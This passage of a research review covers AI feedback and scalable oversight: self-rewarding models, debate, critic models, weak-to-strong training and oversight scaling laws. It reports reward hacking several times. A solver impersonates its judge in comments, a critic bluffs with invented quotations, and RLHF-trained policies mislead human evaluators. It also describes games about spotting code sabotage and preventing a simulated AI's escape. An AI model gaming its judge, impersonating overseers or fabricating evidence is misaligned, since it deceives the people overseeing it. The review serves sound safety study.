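where I is mutual information, as in the bound for step judges. The first statement means that the label adds nothing about H to what the model already contains. The second means that the label can't contain more about H than the model does. Sampling more answers, voting or reasoning for longer changes neither result, because none of these consults people or the bridge's records. The argument does assume that the prompts are uninformative. If people write them, or attach documents, some information gets in that way.

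The strongest reply is that both statements are true, but a model may not use everything it contains. The rules of arithmetic determine whether 8,051 is prime, yet someone who knows the rules still has to work it out. A model might answer that 8,051 is prime when asked for a quick answer, but find that 8,051 = 90² − 7² = 83 × 97 when given time to check. Training the model on the result of the check can correct its quick answer without any outside information. Comparison can help in the same way if a model sometimes writes a rude letter but reliably picks a polite one over it. The generation-verification gap measures this kind of unused ability for answers that can be right or wrong.

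If the reply is right, a model should improve without new labels, especially on tasks where it judges answers better than it writes them. If the objection is right, the improvement should stop once the answers are as good as the judge can recognise. The model should still lack facts it never learnt, and mistakes that affect both its answers and its judgements should persist or spread. Both sets of predictions can be true. The open questions are how much a model improves before it reaches the limit, and whether training it further makes it worse.

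### Self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested the idea on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. Each round of self-training has four steps:

1. A fixed chat model writes new prompts, using the Self-Instruct method.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average counts.
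4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The improved model then writes and judges the answers in the next round. In the table, the first two columns show models trained only on data that people had written or ranked, and the last two show the effect of self-training:

| | Human-written answers | Plus judging examples | First self-trained model | Second self-trained model |
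|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Trivia (Natural Questions) | 34.4% | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, but GPT-4 picked the winning answers, and model judges tend to favour long ones, so some of the gain may reflect length. As a check, three members of the research team compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They also preferred the later models to the baseline, by a growing margin.

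The two tests with fixed answers show no gain from self-training, as we would expect if the objection were right. Yuan and colleagues also found no improvement on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logical reasoning questions, and concluded that their method mainly helps models "better utilize their existing knowledge". The model did become a slightly better judge, but human data accounted for 13.6 points of the rise in agreement and self-training for only 3.0.

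The loop also depended more on people and other models than its name suggests. People had written the 3,200 answers that the model first imitated. The model wrote the 1,630 judging examples it was trained on, but each was kept only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The prompts came from a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained on a large set of human preferences, and Claude 2's comparisons of saved versions of the model determined when each round stopped.

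### Judging the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses the concern that a judge that hardly improves will soon limit the model it trains. In its method, the model writes answers, judges them, and then acts as a meta-judge that assesses its own judgements. For each prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers and judged each one eleven times. For the answer whose scores varied most, it then compared the judgements in pairs, choosing the one it considered more accurate. The first two rounds of DPO trained the model on both its preferred answers and its preferred judgements, and the last two only on the answers.

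To limit length, the researchers treated answers with scores close to the highest as equally good and picked the shortest as the winner. If the scores for a prompt ran from 3 to 5, for example, a setting of 0.4 would count all answers scoring 4.2 or more as equally good. They picked the longest of the low-scoring answers as the loser.

They also repeated the self-rewarding method with the same model and length control, which makes the experiment a replication of the earlier work:

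| | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

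The AlpacaEval figures adjust for length, and answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so longer answers can't explain these gains. However, GPT-4 again chose the winners. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, the final difference between the methods is within the margin of error.

The meta-judge worked poorly. In the first round it preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time, and in the second round 98% of the time. Training on those choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

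On 170 pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had a clear preference, the starting model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time and the final model 57.4%. On pairs that each model had picked as its own best and worst answers, the final agreement was 64.5% with the meta-judge and 64.4% without it. The answers had improved a great deal while the judge had barely changed, so the reply is right that even a mediocre judge can bring out unused ability. But having the same model judge its own judgements did little to improve the judge. DeepSeek's meta-verifier for proofs could contribute more because it was trained on mathematicians' grades.

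### Later tests

Two follow-ups try to get better judgements out of the same model. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding had worked poorly in mathematics and has the model judge single reasoning steps instead. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model so that its different ways of judging agree. This can remove random errors, but the judgements can agree and still be wrong.

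In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on maths problems, using each model's majority answers as labels. The models' accuracy rose, then fell sharply, as in other experiments with majority votes. Judged against answer keys, the labels had been getting less accurate before the fall. When the researchers left out every problem on which the vote was wrong, training remained stable.

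That comparison supports both sides. The model's correct votes were useful training data even though they contained nothing new, and its wrong votes caused the collapse. But leaving out the wrong votes required knowing the true answers.

### Model collapse is a different loop

Self-rewarding is easy to confuse with model collapse, in which models deteriorate because they train on text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. Later models were worse at predicting real articles and began to produce text that the first model would never have written.

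Rare content disappears first. If a word makes up one in every thousand words, a random sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model that learns only from that sample will never use it. With realistic amounts of data, a word can take a long time to disappear. In the simple distributions that *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) analyses, that time is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

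Keeping original data in the training set largely prevents the problem. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of it in every generation, performance declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on children's stories, and each generation wrote as many stories as the original set contained. Errors increased with every generation when the new stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

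A simplified linear model explains the difference. If new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so a hundred generations add a hundred times as much as one. If data accumulates, generation i adds only about 1/i² as much as the first, because its data is a smaller part of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error never exceeds about 1.65 times what the first generation adds. In this experiment, the original stories were a fixed reference, and that was enough to prevent collapse even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them.

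Model collapse results from copying text without judging it. In self-rewarding, the model judges the text and is trained to move away from what it would usually write, so the main danger is that it judges wrongly. Keeping the original data stops a model from forgetting it, but doesn't correct a judge that prefers the wrong answers. Sharpening during self-training can also make a model's answers less varied.

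### What a few human labels can correct

People don't have to label everything to break the circle. A small random sample can show how far a judge is off, and the correction then applies to all its labels:

estimate = judge's average over all cases − judge's average overstatement in the cases people also labelled

Suppose a judge makes 10,000 comparisons and favours a new model in 70% of them. People label 200 of the same cases, and on those 200 the judge favours the new model 6 percentage points more often than the people do. Subtracting that difference from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 64%.

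In each double-labelled case, the judge's label minus the human label is 1, 0 or −1. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of 0.5 / √200 = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. The other 9,800 cases add almost no uncertainty, so the true figure probably lies between 57% and 71%.

The 200 human labels alone would have given an error of √(0.64 · 0.36 / 200), or 3.4 points. The corrected estimate, which also uses the judge's 10,000 labels, is no more accurate, because the judge and the people disagreed in about a quarter of cases, as the standard deviation of 0.5 shows. With the best weights, a weighted average of the corrected and human-only estimates has an error of 3.1 points, the same as about 245 human labels alone would give.

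Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how large this saving can be. With unlimited judge labels, the best unbiased correction is worth as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. It is 0.43 in the example, which gives a factor of 1.23. They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed.

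A good model makes few mistakes, and a judge no more accurate than the model makes at least as many. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are right and a judge assesses 90 of the 100 correctly. At one extreme, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones, so half its rejections are false. This gives ρ² = 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. At the other extreme, the judge accepts every answer, which is also correct 90 times out of 100 but saves no human work.

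In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels helped a little. The maximum factor also rises when judging is easier than answering. It is four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. The theorem applies to measuring a model's average score under random sampling, not to training, but it limits how much a judge can reduce the work of confirming that a self-trained model has improved.

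The correction also requires that people, not a model, produce the labels treated as human. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, experts scored 15 of the 54 test cases for code quality, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of its agreement figures therefore compare one model's judgement with another's.

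### Choosing where to spend labels

In training, the choice of cases can matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues measure how much a true answer would change what the model learns from a problem:

gap = ‖A − Ã‖

A lists the weights that GRPO gives to each attempt when it uses the true answer, and Ã lists those it gives when it uses the majority vote. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. Suppose five of eight attempts at a problem agree on the same wrong answer:

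| The other three attempts | Gap |
|---|---|
| All wrong | 2.8 |
| One right | 4.9 |
| All right | 5.7 |

Checking against the true answer keeps training from reinforcing wrong attempts, but training can reinforce a right attempt only if the model has produced one.

Nobody can calculate the gap without the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts it. One small classifier uses features such as the lengths of the attempts and the spread of their answers to estimate whether the vote is right, and CARE keeps the votes it rates most likely to be right. A second classifier estimates the gap for the other problems. CARE buys true answers for those with the largest estimated gaps and drops the rest. Both classifiers are trained on the answers bought so far.

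| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, with true answers for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

The figures are averages over six maths tests. Adding true answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, because the model still trained on wrong votes for many of the others. Training on that fifth alone worked better than also training on the votes for the rest. With CARE, the same number of true answers recovered more than half of the remaining gain for the 4-billion-parameter model and nearly 90% for the largest. So a little outside information can break the circularity if the model also stops learning from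 its least reliable labels. The true answers were reference answers to maths problems, though, and human preferences are noisier.

### Reusing people's reasons

A choice between two answers contains at most one bit of information, and a judge can choose correctly for a bad reason. Written critiques contain much more, but few datasets include them. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 human critiques to improve training on another 48,000 pairs that had only preference labels.

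Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turned each human critique into a list of points that a sound critique of those two answers should make. A rubric writer learnt to produce such lists for new pairs, and a checker learnt to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. During training, a judge that picks the wrong answer gets no reward. One that picks the right answer gets a reward of 1 plus a bonus proportional to

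q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique that matches three of five points and misses two has q = 6/8 = 0.75. If it gets one of those two wrong instead of leaving it out, q falls to 6/9 = 0.67.

On seven benchmarks for judges, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 69.2, compared with 65.9 when only its verdicts earned a reward. For a 12-billion-parameter judge, the averages were 70.3 and 67.4. Results improved with more human critiques, even with the same number of preference labels. Training a policy with the larger judge raised its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 84.8% to 87.1%, whereas training it with a verdict-only judge lowered the score to 83.7%.

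The human reasons therefore influenced the judge on four times as many pairs as people had explained. Models still wrote the criteria and checked the critiques, so a point no human critic raised might be missing everywhere.

### Facts and values

The answer to a factual question doesn't depend on opinion. A developer can run the code, look up the date or measure the bridge, and a human label is only a convenient substitute for these checks. Some model judges now make such checks themselves. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach their verdicts through explicit checks instead of giving an immediate opinion. If the check uses a source outside the model, the objection about circularity no longer applies.

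A model's judgement that a condolence letter is too formal can only be checked against what people think, because their opinions are the standard. A model trained on many human opinions may predict new ones well, but its own judgements can't show that tastes have changed or that its training data left some people out.

An apparent bias in a judge can turn out to be part of the human standard. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes a judge's preference for length. The method improved rankings on a dataset where the human standard ignored length, but worsened them on a set of summaries where people's quality scores rose with length (a correlation of 0.79). The judge's verdicts alone could not show whether the human standard favored length.

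Many tasks involve both kinds of question. In the bicarbonate example, the formula gives the dose for a full correction, but how much risk to accept for a faster recovery is partly a value judgement. People can write down part of the standard, as Anthropic did with its constitution. Training on such a text isn't circular, because the principles come from people, but only people can judge whether the model applies them as intended.

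Experts' assessments may not stay valid for long. *EuroExec* (2026) had experts assess models' answers to open-ended business decisions. It warns that another group of experts would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models will eventually require repeating the whole study because the original experts will no longer be available. The one model judge it tested showed the biases already known from other work.

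## Does model feedback help people supervise models more capable than they are?

Experts can assess a business decision, even if their assessments soon go out of date, but they may be unable to assess a million lines of code written by a model more capable than they are.

Model feedback can serve two aims here, which are easy to confuse: replacing a person's judgement and improving it. A judge that agreed with a human reviewer about every program would be a perfect replacement, but it would also approve every bug the reviewer missed. An aid has to point out those bugs, so agreement with unaided people can't measure how well it works. People also keep different jobs:

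| Method | What models do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, as in Constitutional AI | Compare or score answers | Write the principles and audit samples |
| Critiques | Point out possible flaws | Read the critiques and give the verdict |
| Debate | Argue for opposing answers | Decide the dispute |
| Weak-to-strong training | Learn from labels that contain mistakes | Label as well as they can |

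Even when models provide nearly all the feedback, people can still set the objectives, supply the initial data and run independent audits, as Yang and colleagues point out in their survey of training beyond human supervision.

### Critiques for human evaluators

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. Labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws and criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% when working alone.

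To test whether the extra flaws that labellers reported with help were real, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers also judged whether each reported flaw was real, and the share of real ones hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it). Because the lists were longer with help, labellers reported more real flaws per summary (0.96 instead of 0.62) but also more false ones (roughly 0.4 instead of 0.2).

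A critic can help only with the flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between detecting and explaining flaws did not clearly shrink as models grew. Even a large model's critiques may therefore omit something that would have changed the evaluator's mind.

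*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) moved from summaries to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs, and could tell which critiques had found the bug because they knew where it was. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these rankings with RLHF.

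Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on programs with ChatGPT's own mistakes. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions were more complete than critiques by people alone and had fewer invented bugs than critiques by CriticGPT alone. They caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone, so the contractors contributed mainly by deleting invented bugs.

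OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% seems to cover only answers it had flagged. Still, it found hundreds of errors that the original raters had missed.

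McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on labels from contractors assisted by a critic. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but noted that a critic can remove some human biases and introduce new ones, which could make RLHF work worse.

### Debate

Someone who reads a single critique still has to decide whether it is right. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions.

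Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate:

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of model judges |
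|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by sampling several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser.

The judge hadn't read the story, so debate may have helped just by showing the judge the relevant passages. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with model judges on nine tasks. Debate clearly beat answering without help only on tasks where the judge couldn't see a source text, and even then a judge that read the text did better. In mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where there was no hidden text, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage.

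Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the experiment assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. A judge that always believed the adviser would therefore be right 50% of the time. If the adviser instead chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would score 80%. When Kenton and colleagues let advisers choose, judges were as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. Training on those verdicts would reinforce the adviser's mistakes. Judges accepted wrong choices much less often in debates.

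### Later tests of debate

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also hid nothing from the judge but got better results. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic decided whether to agree, and a weaker judge ruled on the solution. In three of five pairings of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. The score weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong solutions, as false positives fell by 7 to 10 points.

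In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at classifying solutions and the judge verifies the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers can test for both conditions in advance. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, so one critique may be enough for judging fixed models.

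*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human judges. The questions came from ten little-known areas of science and technology, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants had a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

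Debate corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is a low score on a question with two options. The five experiments had 507 participants, or about 100 each, so the result isn't clearly better than chance. Groups that combined their answers in a weighted vote did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

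The second half of the title is too sweeping. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so they had less room to improve than the human participants.

### Training with debate

In all these experiments, the models being judged were fixed. A policy in training adapts to its judge, so critiques and debate would have to be shown to help during training.

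*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested this in mathematics. A Gemini model wrote solutions, and the same model in a second role criticised them. A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

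Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learnt to insert comments that posed as the judge or as a critic. Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
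| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Accuracy was 72.6% with a judge alone, 74.7% with the critic, and 77.3% with true answers, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy from collapsing probably matters more than the two extra points.

The critic also learnt to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly compensated for the weaker judge. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected them.

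Rewarding the critic for being right, whatever its verdict, may not be enough to fix this. In a separate experiment with true labels, the critic quickly learnt to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. A capable critic is therefore of limited use to a judge that can't follow its arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models cooperate rather than compete, reducing their disagreement to simpler points that a much weaker judge can check.

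### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Critiques and debate try to improve the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked instead how much a strong model can learn from labels that stay poor. A small model stood in for the human supervisor. OpenAI trained it on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

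PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

A student can do better than its supervisor if it already has the knowledge needed for the task and the labels mainly show it which task to do. The reply to the circularity objection relies on the same unused knowledge. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. The strongest student recovered only about 25% with the weakest supervisor, but nearly 80% when training also reinforced the student's own confident predictions over the labels.

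The results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student learnt to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped, but finding that moment required true labels.

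Later work supports this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and warns against training for too long. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found in an image-recognition test that the share of the performance gap recovered fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker relative to the student. Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline in chess but not on language tasks, where stronger students recovered more.

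The experiment may also make the problem look easier than it is. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of human writing on tasks like these, so it already contained good answers. The training data of a model that surpasses people will contain few examples of superhuman work, and the model's knowledge may be harder to elicit with human labels.

### Chains of supervisors

If a large gap in ability is the problem, several small steps might avoid it. People could supervise a slightly stronger model, which would then supervise a stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such a chain would work by treating each step as a game between an overseer and a model trying to evade it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the overseer wins with probability

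p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H the other model's. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points for the evading model leaves the overseer with 9%. These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues assume that skill depends on general ability in three stages. It stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model has mastered the game.

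They fitted these lines to results from four games and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability. At that distance, users of a chatbot comparison site would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. Each estimate assumes the best number of intermediate steps:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
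|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge that guesses is right half the time. The trend for debate was more encouraging, since more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. More steps of oversight helped in games where greater ability benefited overseers more than the models trying to evade them. A single step was best when the evading model had the advantage even against an equally capable overseer.

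A chain succeeds only if every step does. If it has four steps, each 90% reliable and failing independently, it succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

The links probably don't fail independently, since models share many of their errors, and one that has learnt a blind spot from its supervisor may pass it on. But if each of the four links is 90% reliable overall, the chain succeeds between 60% and 90% of the time. The lower figure applies if their failures never coincide, and the higher if they all fail on the same occasions.

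Later links may be less reliable than the first, which is a more serious problem. A four-link chain with reliabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% would succeed only 48% of the time. Engels and colleagues measured single steps and acknowledge that real errors could build up, or cancel out, from one step to the next. They also prompted models to act as adversaries, which may produce different behavior from what a model would learn in training.

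Burns and colleagues trained a chain of models, with two of intermediate size between the weakest supervisor and the final student. This approach helped considerably in chess, only a little on language tasks, and not at all in predicting human preferences.

### Policies that learn to convince their evaluator

Reward hacking is harder to correct when the policy's wrong answers also convince people, because people can't reject mistakes they don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program.

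RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their work more often. In one version of the question-answering experiment, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

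These numbers no longer support the paper's conclusion about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The original results may still show that models trained on a badly flawed reward can fool people.

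Policies have repeatedly learnt to exploit model judges, as in the debate experiment at Google DeepMind. The evidence that they exploit human judges is much weaker. Some of the tricks that work on models would probably fail on people, who are unlikely to mistake a comment in the solution for their own verdict. A false but fluent argument is harder to dismiss, and a person who relies on a model's critique can be misled by the critic as well as the policy.

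### Audits with known answers

To measure how easily evaluators are fooled, developers can include questions to which they already know the answers. Suppose evaluators check 200 wrong answers and approve 60 of them before training, but 100 of 200 afterwards. The false-positive rate has risen from 30% to 50%, and the sampling error of three to four points in each figure is too small to explain the increase. The developers can then stop training, improve the evaluators' tools or return to an earlier version of the policy.

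The wrong answers in an audit should come from the policy itself. Errors planted by people, like the bugs used to train CriticGPT, don't change as the policy's mistakes do, and McAleese and colleagues warn that planted bugs differ considerably from natural ones. An audit that uses only planted errors could therefore keep giving good results while the policy learns a new way to mislead.

Known answers can also show whether a person performs checks correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses the case where a person questions one model and decides whether to accept its answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Each application needs its own upper limits on both rates, and estimating the first rate requires claims already known to be false.

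Nobody has the answers to the questions where people most need help. Developers can audit an evaluator on easier questions, but its error rate may be much higher on harder ones. They can check some harder questions by waiting to see whether a prediction comes true, running an experiment or paying experts to spend weeks on a few cases, but these methods don't work for every task. When Kenton and colleagues' solver began to exploit the judge, its reward kept rising, and they could tell this wasn't progress only because they had the answers to the maths problems.
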